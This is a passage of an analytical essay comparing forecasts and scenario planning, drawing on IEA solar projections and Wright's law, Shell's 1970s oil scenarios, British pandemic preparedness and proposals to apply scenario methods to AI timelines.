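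Scenarios that assumed much stronger policies also projected too little solar growth. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland compared every Outlook from 1993 to 2022 with what happened, and summarised the results in *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (pv magazine, 2025). The agency had projected total energy demand well, but *Hits and Misses* (Pielke, 2025) uses their data to show that solar additions exceeded even its "normative" scenarios, which start from a climate goal and work out what would achieve it. In the 2022 scenario for net-zero emissions, additions peaked at 657 GW a year in 2040. Actual additions were within 10% of that peak two years after the IEA published the scenario.

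Scenarios that hold policy fixed also leave out some of the growth that falling costs would cause, because governments are more likely to raise their solar targets when prices fall. The IEA attributes China's success to a cycle in which government support and cheaper panels reinforced each other.

Commercial forecasters, who were free to guess at future policies, were also too cautious. In 2019 BloombergNEF expected between 124 and 157 GW of new solar in 2021, but it later raised this to between 160 and 209 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The scenario format was therefore only part of the problem, because forecasters and scenario planners were both reluctant to believe that growth would continue.

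### Wright's law

The cost of solar power has followed a fairly regular pattern, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described for aeroplanes in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed share with each doubling of cumulative production, meaning everything ever made. If c₀ is the cost when cumulative production is z₀, the cost at a later total z is

c = c₀ × (z/z₀)^(−ω).

Each doubling therefore cuts the cost by a share of 1 − 2^(−ω). With ω at 0.32, the cut is 20%.

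Suppose that solar panels follow this 20% rule and that a system costs $100 when the world has 219 GW of solar capacity, the total at the end of 2015. The table compares how long each further fall in cost takes if capacity keeps growing 41% a year with how long it takes if the world adds only 50 GW a year, as the IEA projected in early 2016.

| Total capacity | Cost | Years needed at 41% growth | Years needed at 50 GW a year |
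|---|---|---|---|
| 438 GW | $80 | 2 | 4 |
| 876 GW | $64 | 4 | 13 |
| 1,752 GW | $51 | 6 | 31 |

Anyone who assumes that installation will level off will also conclude that costs will soon fall very little, and the high projected cost of panels then makes the low projection for installation look sensible. Two cautious assumptions can support each other without any evidence for either.

Forecasters can also use a form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. As long as production grows exponentially, the two rules produce nearly the same forecasts.

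### 2,905 projections of one cost

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams using integrated assessment models, which link the economy, the energy system and the climate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relies heavily on these models.

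| | Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020 of a system that cost $100 in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | $77 |
| Upper limit of all projections | Under 6% | More than $54 |
| What happened | 15% | $20 |

All 2,905 scenarios missed the outcome in the same direction, and none was close, so their large number did not mean they covered a wide range of futures. The modellers call such scenarios projections, not forecasts, but a set of projections meant to explore the possibilities should still include something like what happens.

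The method that Way and colleagues prefer adds random variation to Wright's law, so it gives a range of costs instead of a single line. The width of the range depends on how erratic past costs have been and how much data there is. Earlier researchers had tested the method on 50 technologies by forecasting up to 20 years ahead from past dates, using only the data available at each date. Over roughly 6,000 forecasts, the errors were about as large as the method had predicted. Way and colleagues then ran similar tests on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water). Most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% ranges.

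In their own tests, they supplied the amount of each technology that the world went on to build, so the results show that Wright's law predicts cost well for a known level of production. They don't attempt the separate problem of predicting production. But they also cite a forecast published in 2010 that used a simpler version of the law and came much closer to the solar costs of 2020 than any IEA or integrated assessment projection made at the time.

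Extending a single trend can still produce a very wide range of forecasts. Way and colleagues estimate with 95% confidence that solar electricity will cost between about $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the world replaces fossil fuels quickly. Planners who use this forecast have to consider a twentyfold range of costs.

### Floors, growth limits and plausibility

Many of the modellers used Wright's law too, but in their models cost determines how much solar the world builds, and building more lowers the cost. Many of the models also calculate the cheapest plan by assuming that the future is known perfectly. Without limits, such a model would project solar farms being built faster than anyone could find the workers or the land, so modellers capped the growth rate and added floor costs, below which the cost could not fall.

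Way and colleagues collected floor costs that modellers published between 1997 and 2020, and found that actual costs had repeatedly dropped below them. They knew of no empirical evidence for such floors. Caps and floors also push every projection towards less solar at a higher price, so running more scenarios with the same limits does little to widen the range.

Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, suspected that similar arbitrary limits also caused the IEA's flat lines. He noticed that the agency raised its starting point every year to match new data but hardly changed the line's direction after that. Pielke thinks the agency's staff could not imagine such rapid progress, and that "what if?" scenarios may be more useful here than ones based on what seems plausible today. The British AI scenarios depended on a similar sense of what was plausible.

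Still, a forecast needs some limit on growth, as Farmer and François Lafond illustrated in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). Solar energy had grown 42.5% a year for three decades, and a curve fitted to past data showed it supplying 20% of the world's energy in 2027. It will miss that date by a long way. In the IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario, 15.5 terawatts of panels supply 18% of energy, so a 20% share would take about 17 terawatts. The world has been adding roughly 0.6 terawatts a year.

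### Nuclear power and wind farms

Nuclear power shows why a planner can't assume that every steep curve will continue. According to Way and colleagues, it grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar, wind and batteries have grown recently. It then levelled off, and its costs rose. The world has built less nuclear power than any of the IEA's normative scenarios projected since 2010.

Forecasters would have had some warning from the cost record, because nuclear power never had solar's long, steady decline. But Wright's law is less widely useful than the solar case suggests. Way and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Solar belongs to a small group of improving technologies, and a forecaster needs a long cost history to know that a technology is in that group.

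Solar also has an unusually good measure, dollars per watt. Adjusted for inflation, it means much the same in 1980 as in 2020, and the records go back to the 1950s. METR's time horizons go back only to 2019 and are based on a changing set of tasks.

Solar is also a popular example because its trend held. Anyone who looked instead at famous trends that later flattened would draw the opposite lesson. AI Impacts' study of jumps had a similar selection problem. The solar record shows that scenarios can be narrower than a trend forecast, but not how often this happens.

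A trend that holds for one part of a technology may not hold for the whole. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) splits the cost of wind power into turbines, which have become about 4% cheaper each year, and everything else needed to build a wind farm, which has not become cheaper. Suppose the two parts cost $50 each. After 17 years at these rates, the turbines cost $25 and the whole wind farm costs $75, and the total can never fall below $50. A forecaster who fitted one curve to the total would expect it to keep falling at the old rate.

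Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. Farmer was among the researchers who had rejected floor costs four years earlier, but this floor is based on decades of measured installation costs. They find no floor for solar, where both parts have become about 12% cheaper each year.

### The newest comparison

Baumgärtner and Farmer also checked whether the integrated assessment models have caught up. They took about 570 projections from 13 models in the IPCC's latest database and compared the projected cost of building solar and wind farms in 2040 with their own forecasts, assuming the same capacity in each case. If the projections were distributed like the forecasts, half would be above the forecast median and a quarter would be in the cheapest quarter of the forecast distribution.

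| | Solar | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Projections above the forecast median | 85% | 38% |
| Projections in the cheapest quarter of the forecast range | About 11% | 16% |

The models are much closer to the trend than they used to be. Most of the remaining bias for solar disappears when Baumgärtner and Farmer correct out-of-date starting costs. The projections still vary too little for both wind and solar, and no solar projection was in the cheapest 15% of the trend forecast's range. Some scenarios have less solar capacity in 2040 than the world has today. But nobody knows what solar will cost in 2040, so this comparison shows only that the models' projections differ from those of a method that has done well before.

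The IEA's own range for solar is also still narrow. Its 2025 Outlook had the widest range of scenarios so far, according to RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*, but two of its scenarios put average solar additions at 540 GW and 650 GW a year (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*). In November 2026 the agency again forecast flat annual additions, with 3.6 terawatts of new solar between 2026 and 2031, or about 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo (2026), *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*).

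The IEA's forecast of flat solar additions may be right this time. Yearly additions grew about 30% a year between 2016 and 2024, and at that rate they would have reached roughly 770 GW in 2025. According to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), the agency expected nearly 600 GW that year, followed by a slight decline until 2028 because of slowdowns in China and the United States. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, who had documented the agency's past errors, expected additions to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030. If the agency is right, planners who extended the trend after 2024 will have bought too much factory capacity.

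## Shell, pandemic planning and the record of scenarios against surprises

The International Energy Agency's record on solar power is awkward for people who recommend scenarios over forecasts, but their favourite example of success also comes from energy. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell warned of a disruption to oil supplies. In October 1973 Arab producers cut output and imposed an embargo, and within months the price of oil roughly quadrupled. Shell (2013) listed the episode as a "scenario success" in a book marking 40 years of its scenarios.

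Critics of trend charts need cases where a scenario led someone to prepare for an event, and Shell's history is a partial example. British officials planned for a pandemic around a frightening scenario, but it described the wrong disease.

### How Shell's planners saw it coming

From 1965, Shell planned six years ahead with a system called the Unified Planning Machinery, which assumed steady growth. Pierre Wack, an economist who directed Shell's work on the business environment from 1971 to 1981, recalls in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) that longer-range studies cast doubt on this assumption. They indicated that demand for oil was growing so fast that spare production capacity would soon disappear, and the Middle East would have to supply the extra oil.

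The first four scenarios, in 1971, covered a wide range of outcomes. One contained no surprises, and the others assumed much higher taxes in the producing countries, slow economic growth, or more coal and nuclear power. Senior managers couldn't see what to do with them. Wack blamed the scenarios, because they listed uncertainties everyone knew about but didn't help managers judge them.

Wack's team then asked what each oil-producing government would want. A country with 60 billion barrels in the ground that pumps 1.5 billion a year has enough to last 40 years. If it doubles production and finds nothing new, its reserves will last 20, and its government may start to prefer higher prices to higher output. The team expected Iran to move in this direction under all four scenarios. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but couldn't usefully spend the money. No exporter had both ample reserves and a great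 need for revenue, so none had a good reason to pump as much as the demand forecasts required.

In September 1972 the team presented six new scenarios. In three, the oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate a price agreement with the oil companies. These three differed in whether markets, governments or nobody solved the problem. The other three assumed that there would be enough oil, mainly to show managers how much would have to go right. One required "three miracles": huge discoveries everywhere, producers happy to exhaust their oil for money they didn't need, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the necessary reserves. With four independent provinces, the chance that all of them would succeed was 0.3⁴, or less than 1%.

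Much of this reasoning started from extrapolation. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) describes an earlier study by Wack's colleague Ted Newland, which projected that the world would need an extra 110 million barrels of oil a day by 2000. The world used about 77 million barrels a day in total that year. The projection was a poor forecast, but it helped Shell's planners see that the trend could not continue. They extended the trend until it required something producers would refuse to do, then asked what would happen instead.

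The planners also narrowed the range of futures as they became more confident. In 1973 they dropped the scenarios with plentiful oil and treated the disruption as certain, leaving open only its date, its size and people's responses. They kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or 15 years late, to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing too early. The 1973 set was closer to a forecast with an uncertain date than to a range of equally open possibilities, and Wack thought it succeeded where the earlier sets had failed.

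### The price and the date

Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, later reviewed the scenario books. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) lists the prices that the planners considered possible. The last row of the table shows the official price of Gulf crude after the shock.

| Source | Price per barrel |
|---|---|
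| Shell study, January 1971, highest price by 1975 | $2.75 |
| Same study, highest price by 1985 | $3.50 |
| Shell scenarios, January 1973, "Energy Crisis" | $6.15 |
| Jefferson's own guess, before he joined Shell | $10–12 |
| Official price, January 1974 | $11.65 |

The planners therefore expected a break, but about two years later than it came, and the price in even their worst case was only about half the real one. Jefferson, an economist, guessed the price more accurately than any of the scenarios, though he is reporting his own success half a century later.

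Jefferson also disputes when the planners began to use their most famous image, "the Rapids", in which Shell was a canoeist approaching white water. Wack associates it with the 1973 scenarios, but Jefferson says it first appeared in a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. The planners had still given their warning before the embargo, since their January 1973 book had three scenarios with sudden changes in the price and supply of oil before 1980, and in May 1973 they issued a report on the threat to the world economy.

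Turnbull notes that oil companies other than Shell also warned governments about shortages, and Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) mentions a 1967 BP study that predicted producers would restrict supply. That companies without the scenario method reached similar conclusions weakens the case for crediting it with Shell's foresight.

### What managers changed

Wack himself estimated that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios in the following months. The 1973 set did better because it addressed managers' own concerns. The planners told the people who ran oil fields that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told those who ran refineries and tankers to prepare for a low-growth industry. Wack concedes that the embargo soon convinced anyone who still had doubts, so the scenarios' effect is hard to separate from the embargo's.

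Wack describes two benefits of Shell's scenario planning. Shell gave its national companies more freedom to make decisions, because each country would respond to the oil shock differently, and this helped them adjust faster. In 1981, when other companies stockpiled oil after the outbreak of the Iran–Iraq war, Shell sold its surplus before prices fell. Wack doesn't estimate what either decision was worth.

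The historian Bretton Fosbrook has questioned whether the scenarios affected Shell's strategy, and sees them more as a product of business school teaching. Turnbull sympathises with this scepticism but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence the company. Jefferson gives an unflattering example of this influence. The early scenarios made coal and nuclear power look promising, and in 1973 they led Shell to buy half of a company developing a gas-cooled nuclear reactor. Shell concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and its partner bought out Shell's half in 1981.

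This is fairly strong evidence that scenarios can widen what a company prepares for, because Shell spent money on a future without cheap oil. It also shows that preparing for more futures can be expensive. Oil became scarce and costly, as the planners had expected, but the reactor still failed. In Jefferson's experience, the scenarios were more useful for talking managers out of investments, such as an expansion of oil refining that senior managers wanted in 1981.

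### Iran, the price collapse and the climate

An article in strategy+business, a management magazine, credits Shell's scenario planners with alerting its directors to the price shock of 1979, the oil market's collapse in 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. Jefferson remembers the first two differently. He recalls realizing in March 1976 that the Shah of Iran's opponents would eventually overthrow him, but only one other member of the scenario team agreed. A scenario book of June 1978 did mention a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran. He says that Wack and Newland, whom he calls "incorrigible optimists", paid too little attention to the risk and then failed to prepare soon enough for the later fall in prices.

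Jefferson had moved to Shell's European organisation by then, and says that his scenarios there included both the rise in prices and the fall. He is not a neutral witness, because his account credits him with getting right what his more famous colleagues got wrong. But if he is correct, the scenario team had the same difficulty accepting an unwelcome possibility that Wack had complained of in managers.

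The planners did anticipate one slow change, the rise of solar power. In January 1977 they picked solar panels as the non-oil source most likely to challenge coal and nuclear power, because they expected panel costs to fall steeply, though not before the first few decades of the twenty-first century. This long-range judgment, which relied on a falling cost curve, was better than those in many later solar scenarios.

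Climate change was a more serious omission. Andersson found almost nothing in the scenario archive about the effects of burning fossil fuels until the late 1980s. Shell knew about the subject before then, since Jefferson says that it helped to fund a scientific workshop on carbon in 1977 and completed an internal study of the greenhouse effect in 1985.

Andersson thinks the scenarios were also meant to shape other people's expectations. She argues that from the late 1960s, oil companies faced producers who wanted control of their oil, environmentalists who spoke of limits to growth, and Western governments tempted to regulate. Shell's scenarios repeatedly contrasted a harmonious world of open markets with a declining one of state control. Turnbull describes how Shell took its warnings to the British government and recommended energy conservation, partly to discourage governments from interfering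 in its business.

This makes the scenarios less like a neutral survey of possible futures, but it doesn't make the oil warning false. The risk in using scenarios written by an interested party is that they may all make the same policy look good. For example, if an AI company published one scenario of prosperity under light regulation and another of decline under heavy regulation, both would favor light regulation.

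In the Harvard Business Review (2013), Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers make the more modest claim that the team had "to some extent" envisioned the decade's oil crises, which is about as much as the documents support.

### Half of 22 studies

Shell's planners at least put a sudden break in their scenarios. "The Future Shocks" (2005), by Philip van Notten, A. M. Sleegers and Marjolein van Asselt, reviewed 22 scenario studies to see how often others did the same. Eleven of them contained a discontinuity, according to the summary in *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), which RAND researchers wrote for the European Environment Agency. The review used "discontinuity" broadly, for a disruptive break in society.

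Method mattered, since ten of the 11 studies with a discontinuity relied on discussion and qualitative judgment, one used a formal procedure, and none used computer models. Purpose may have mattered too, because seven of the 11 aimed to explore the future and raise awareness, while four aimed to help people decide what to do. The sample is small and was not random. Even in a random sample of 22 studies, finding discontinuities in half would be compatible with a true share of about 30% to 70%.

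In 1999, a US commission on national security led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman reviewed 20 scenario studies of threats to the United States and found even less variety. Eleven used Shell's method or a variant of it, and all 20 tended to extrapolate current concerns. The commission warned of large terrorist attacks on American soil two years before September 11, 2001, so experts at the time could imagine such a threat.

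Part of the explanation is how teams build scenarios. Many pick the two most important uncertainties and use them as the axes of a grid, which gives four scenarios. Theo Postma and Franz Liebl, cited by the European Environment Agency, argue that this tends to exclude paradoxical developments because they seem inconsistent with the grid's logic. For example, a team with one axis for economic growth and one for employment might reject a future in which output rises sharply while jobs disappear. The British AI scenarios of 2026 did include something close to that.

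People also avoid discontinuities in scenarios for social reasons. Van Notten and his colleagues found that scenario developers associated discontinuity with something negative. In his doctoral thesis, *Writing on the Wall* (2005), Van Notten concludes that an organisation has to build a "culture of curiosity" and can't simply commission a study.

*Global Discontinuity* (2023) makes a similar criticism of environmental and social scenarios. It attributes what it calls "continuity bias" to four causes: many analysts believe that change is gradual, scientists dislike speculation, governments that sponsor assessments want politically acceptable results, and modellers prefer futures that their equations can produce. When the UN's climate panel wrote its emissions scenarios in 2000, it explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, and governments would not even allow imaginative titles.

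These explanations are plausible, though they rest mostly on the writers' experience. The paper also goes too far in calling continuity arguably the least plausible future. Solar costs and AI time horizons both followed steady trends for years while many experts expected them to level off. A set of scenarios needs futures in which a trend breaks and futures in which it continues further than people find comfortable.

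### Britain prepares for influenza

Before 2020, British officials based emergency plans on a "reasonable worst case" for each risk, which is the worst version of an event that planners consider plausible after discarding the highly unlikely ones. Unlike Shell, departments generally used only one scenario for each risk.

The government's public risk register of 2017 had separate entries for pandemic influenza and other new infectious diseases. An influenza pandemic could infect half the population and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, while another new infectious disease might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. The register included no scenario in which a disease other than influenza spread as widely as pandemic influenza.

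Covid-19 was such a disease, and by the end of 2023 it had contributed to more than 235,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, well within the range planners had considered for influenza. They had therefore considered a pandemic of about the right size but with the wrong characteristics. Britain had spent £424 million between 2006 and 2013 on stockpiling Tamiflu, an influenza drug that doesn't work against coronaviruses. Its emergency stockpile of protective equipment contained no gowns.

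The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government had only one pandemic strategy, from 2011, and officials virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. The strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the dead. It gave too little attention to preventing infections or to the social and economic harm that trying to prevent them could cause.

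The most important gap was the lack of a system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that officials could expand quickly. In February 2020 the government's scientific advisers noted that the public health agency could trace the contacts of only about five new cases a week, or perhaps 50 if it expanded. Ministers and officials also had not properly considered a national lockdown before they had to decide on one.

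Past data explain part of the mistake. Influenza had caused four pandemics since 1918, while the coronavirus outbreaks of SARS, from 2002, and MERS, from 2012, had both stayed limited, so a forecaster who counted past events would also have put influenza first. But two outbreaks are far too few to show that the next one would stay small. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from few cases, gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s events in n trials. With no pandemics in two outbreaks, the estimated chance that the next one becomes a pandemic is 1/4. The rule is crude because it ignores what virologists knew about the two diseases, but nothing in the record justified a ceiling of 100 deaths.

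Using a single scenario made the mistake worse. A department can use a reasonable worst case to estimate how many beds or doses it may need, and ministers can use it to compare a pandemic with a flood. But it does not test whether a plan depends on one feature of the danger. Two smaller scenarios, one with a virus that spreads before people have symptoms and one with a virus that no drug treats effectively, would have revealed more of the plan's weaknesses than raising the death toll in the single scenario.

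Institutional habit explains why warnings had so little effect. In 2016, officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS in Exercise Alice, which identified a need for contact tracing and quarantine. Later that year Exercise Cygnus, based on influenza, showed that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. By June 2020 the government had fully carried out only eight of the 22 detailed lessons from Cygnus. Officials had considered the right kind of future but hadn't prepared for it. Habit therefore seems to have contributed at least as much to the failure as the choice of scenario did, since writing a second scenario would not have produced a tracing system.

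In 2015 a traveller brought MERS into South Korea, and 186 people caught it. The government then expanded its powers to trace contacts and made it easier to approve new tests in an emergency. It made these changes because of the outbreak, not because it had considered a wider set of scenarios. Like Britain, South Korea prepared for something like its last outbreak, but MERS resembled Covid-19 more closely than Britain's last outbreak did.

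Hallett recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst cases, and that outsiders challenge its plans. She also wanted a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. In its response of January 2025, the government kept the reasonable worst case as a planning tool but said it had broadened the assessment around it. Health officials now plan for diseases that spread by five routes: air, touch, food and water, insects and other carriers, and blood or sex. The government also held a national exercise in autumn 2025.

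Keeping a common benchmark is defensible if departments also use the other scenarios. The public register had already replaced influenza with an unnamed pandemic in 2023, but its worst case was still a respiratory disease that could kill up to 840,000 people. A hurried official could again plan only for that number.

### When the worst case takes over

Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, worry that scenarios are too extreme, whereas the usual complaint is that they are too tame. They studied how American security agencies use fictional scenarios to think about AI and other new technologies. When agencies can't estimate how likely an event is, they use these scenarios to ask how bad it would be.

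Scenarios can help because planners tend to round small probabilities down to zero, as American officials did when they dismissed warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons. A good exercise can also reveal weaknesses that matter in many futures. Dark Winter, a 2001 simulation of a smallpox attack, showed that American hospitals had no spare capacity and that federal and state officials would clash.

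But Montgomery and Nelson argue that a frightening story can make people neglect probability. They mention the "one percent doctrine" in American policy before the Iraq war, under which officials treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty. A government that did this with 100 such threats would, on average, prepare for 99 that never happened. Detail makes the problem worse because people find elaborate stories more believable, as experiments on scenarios have also found. Even planners who receive several scenarios may fixate on one.

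According to the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, 90% of RAND's 1960 scenarios of nuclear war began with a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was very unlikely. These scenarios may have increased the risk of accidental war, because a country that expects a surprise attack keeps its missiles ready to launch at once.

Montgomery and Nelson would limit scenarios to a "minimal rewrite" of the future, without heroic assumptions about technology, and would exclude any that depend on machine learning methods that don't yet exist. This rule would keep out a lot of nonsense, but it is too strict for AI. In 2020 nobody had trained a language model to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and by 2026 that method had helped produce much of AI's progress. A planner who followed the rule in 2020 would have left out that progress. A better safeguard would be to require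 writers to state what breakthrough a scenario needs and what early sign of it would appear.

The two criticisms can both be true of the same plan. RAND's surprise attack was terrifying, but it closely resembled Pearl Harbor, with nuclear weapons added. Britain's reasonable worst case had 750,000 deaths from a disease that doctors had known for centuries. Planners can make a scenario more extreme by raising the numbers in a familiar story, and they may then feel that they have thought about the unthinkable. The number of different kinds of preparation that a set of scenarios requires is a better guide to its range than the severity of its worst case.

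### Scoring a method that makes no predictions

Scenario planners, unlike forecasters, can rarely be shown to be wrong. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) states that scenarios are not "projections, predictions, or preferences", and the Harvard Business Review article says that Shell's method was never really about prediction. Yet Shell called its 1973 scenarios a success because something like them happened. By that standard, scenarios that don't resemble what happened should count against the method.

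Suppose a forecaster gives a range from l to u that should contain the result with probability 1 − α. One common score is the width of the range, u − l, plus a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better. The width term discourages ranges too wide to be useful, and the penalty discourages ranges that are too narrow.

Suppose that Shell's scenarios of January 1973 had covered prices from $3 to $6.15. The actual price of $11.65 was $5.50 above the top of that range. If the planners meant the range to have an 80% chance of containing the price, α is 0.2 and the score is 3.15 + 10 × 5.50, or about 58. If they meant 98%, the score is about 553. An uninformative range from $1 to $30 would have scored 29 in either case. But the planners attached no probability to their scenarios, so α is undefined and the score can't be calculated.

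The European Environment Agency describes three tests that Mike Hulme and Suraje Dessai proposed for scenarios: whether the future resembled the scenario, whether the decisions that followed proved robust, and whether people learned anything. The second is the most relevant to strategists, but it requires knowing what they would have done without the scenario. A successful warning can also prevent the event that would have shown it was right. If Britain had stopped Covid-19 with a large tracing system, many people would have called the system a waste of money.

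The European Environment Agency's review covered 52 works and found little compelling evidence for the strong claims made about scenarios. Only one study had compared the performance of organisations that did and didn't use them, among British water companies and computer consultancies. Consultancies that used scenarios had better profits, but the results for water companies were mixed. The consultancies' profits may also have led them to use scenarios, rather than the reverse, since a profitable firm has more time and money for planning. The review found no study that had later checked whether organisations that used scenarios chose more robust strategies.

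The case studies are more encouraging, but most describe a single exercise and report that it went well. Nobody knows the real rates of success and publication, but suppose that 30 of every 100 exercises help, and that people publish half of the successes and one in 20 of the failures. Readers would see 15 successes and three or four failures, and conclude that the method works about four times in five.

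A few researchers have published accounts of scenario exercises that failed. Gerard Hodgkinson and George Wright described managers who rejected scenarios because they saw no way to deal with the threats in them. Companies have little reason to let outsiders write such accounts, and their scenarios are often confidential. Historians can check Shell's story because Wack's papers are in an archive at Oxford. The public learned how British pandemic planning failed because an inquiry had the legal power to demand documents and question ministers.

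## Proposals to combine forecasts with scenarios

Several groups have proposed combining forecasts with scenarios, because scenarios are hard to score and forecasters can answer only the questions someone thinks to ask. Each proposal addresses a weakness in one of the methods, but there is little evidence so far that any of the proposals improves plans for AI.

### Triggers for a review

Sarma and colleagues use forecasts to decide which scenarios to write. If credible forecasters disagree about whether AI will match people in 2029 or 2047, planners can write a scenario for each date instead of settling on a year in between. Planners then concentrate on futures that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially ones that nobody has prepared for. Similarly, defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

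Next, planners choose observable events that would make them reassess their assumptions, such as AI finishing multiweek software projects alone. The right evidence depends on the policy. Security measures should be based on what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help to design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Governments can wait for actual job losses before helping displaced workers, but they have to start preparing earlier because passing the laws and setting up the programmes takes years. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

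Sarma and colleagues don't want triggers to set off automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, without much change in policy. Officials also can't know in advance which response will suit the circumstances. Avoiding automatic responses is sensible, but a trigger that leads only to a review is easy to ignore. A ministry could guard against this by choosing a default measure that takes effect unless officials decide otherwise within, say, 60 days.

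The most serious objection is that strategists may not have time to respond after they observe a trigger. Suppose a ministry needs two years to build a team that can inspect AI systems, and wants it ready before AI can do tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. If it waits until the time horizon reaches three working weeks (120 hours), about four doublings remain. They would take 28 months at METR's long-run rate of seven months per doubling, but less than 15 months at the latest rate of 3.6 months. To get two full years at the faster rate, the ministry would have to act at about 20 hours, a level that the best systems passed in 2026.

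Waiting for a trigger would therefore already be a mistake for anything this slow to build. Sarma and colleagues accept the general point. They note that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready by the time some laboratory leaders expect human-level AI, between 2026 and 2029. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and prioritize what they can do quickly. Triggers remain useful for measures that take weeks, such as demanding a laboratory's test results.

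Their own scenarios largely assume that the current trend in AI will continue. They do not develop a scenario of long stagnation, even though they consider its causes plausible, including a technical plateau, tighter credit and public backlash. That scenario would probably have met their selection rule, because it is plausible and would matter a great deal to anyone counting on AI to replace staff. They also cite no agency that planned better for AI by following this procedure.

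### Questions about early signs

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) think that scenarios give policymakers too wide a view of the future and that individual forecasts give too narrow a one. Under their method, planners first write several contrasting scenarios and list what they would expect to see within a year or two if each one were coming true. They turn these signs into questions, and skilled forecasters estimate the answers. As the forecasts change and the answers become known, planners give more weight to some scenarios and less to others, then write new questions.

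Each question has to pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who can see the future could answer it without asking for clarification. One trigger in RAND's report, AI "substantially" automating more than half of AI research, would fail this test. A clairvoyant would have to ask whether that meant half of the tasks, the hours or the spending.

In an invented example of the updating, an official gives a 40% chance to a take-off by 2030 and 60% to a slowdown, and picks two signs to check at the end of 2027. One is that METR has published a time horizon of at least 167 hours, a working month. The other is that the AI company with the highest revenue has at least doubled that revenue during 2027.

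| Sign by the end of 2027 | Chance if a take-off is coming | Chance if a slowdown is coming |
|---|---|---|
| 167-hour time horizon | 90% | 45% |
| Revenue doubles | 75% | 25% |

If T is take-off, S is slowdown and E is the evidence, Bayes' rule gives

P(T | E) = P(E | T) P(T) / [P(E | T) P(T) + P(E | S) P(S)].

The calculation is easier with odds. The official starts with odds of 2 to 3 on a take-off, a 40% chance. The time-horizon sign is twice as likely in a take-off as in a slowdown, so seeing it raises the odds to 4 to 3, or 57%. The revenue sign is three times as likely, so seeing both raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If only the time-horizon sign appears, the chance of a take-off falls to 31%, and if neither appears, it falls to 4%.

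The official can update the estimate before the end of 2027. The numbers in the table imply a 63% chance of a 167-hour horizon. If good forecasters put it at 80%, the official can average the chances of a take-off with and without that horizon, 57% and 11%, using weights of 80% and 20%. This raises the estimated chance of a take-off from 40% to 48%. Scoblic and Tetlock consider such early warning the main advantage over the older intelligence practice of watching for suspicious events.

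The calculation assumes that, within each scenario, seeing one sign doesn't make the other more likely. If revenue doubled only because models could do longer tasks, the official would be counting the same evidence twice. In the extreme case, the estimate should stay at 57% after revenue doubles. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore recommend a varied set of questions.

Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a future that isn't in the set. A political stop to AI development starts at zero here, so it stays at zero whatever the evidence. Suppose the United States bans large training runs in 2027, which the official thought 1% likely before a take-off and 3% likely before a slowdown. The rule then gives an 82% chance of a slowdown, as if AI had reached its technical limits. If the official had given a political stop a 5% chance from the start, and thought a ban 90% likely in that case, the ban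 would have raised the probability of a political stop to 68%.

Before the ban, the two scenarios together implied only about a 2% chance of it. An event this improbable under every scenario suggests that the set may be incomplete, and planners can check for such events without having imagined the missing future. This is only a partial remedy, because planners can't run the check until the event has happened, and improbable events also occur when the set is complete.

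The evidence for the forecasting half of the method is good. In a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, Tetlock's best forecasters scored 30% better than intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. But Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even these forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. The method therefore depends on short-term signs being informative about the distant future, which Scoblic and Tetlock do not test.

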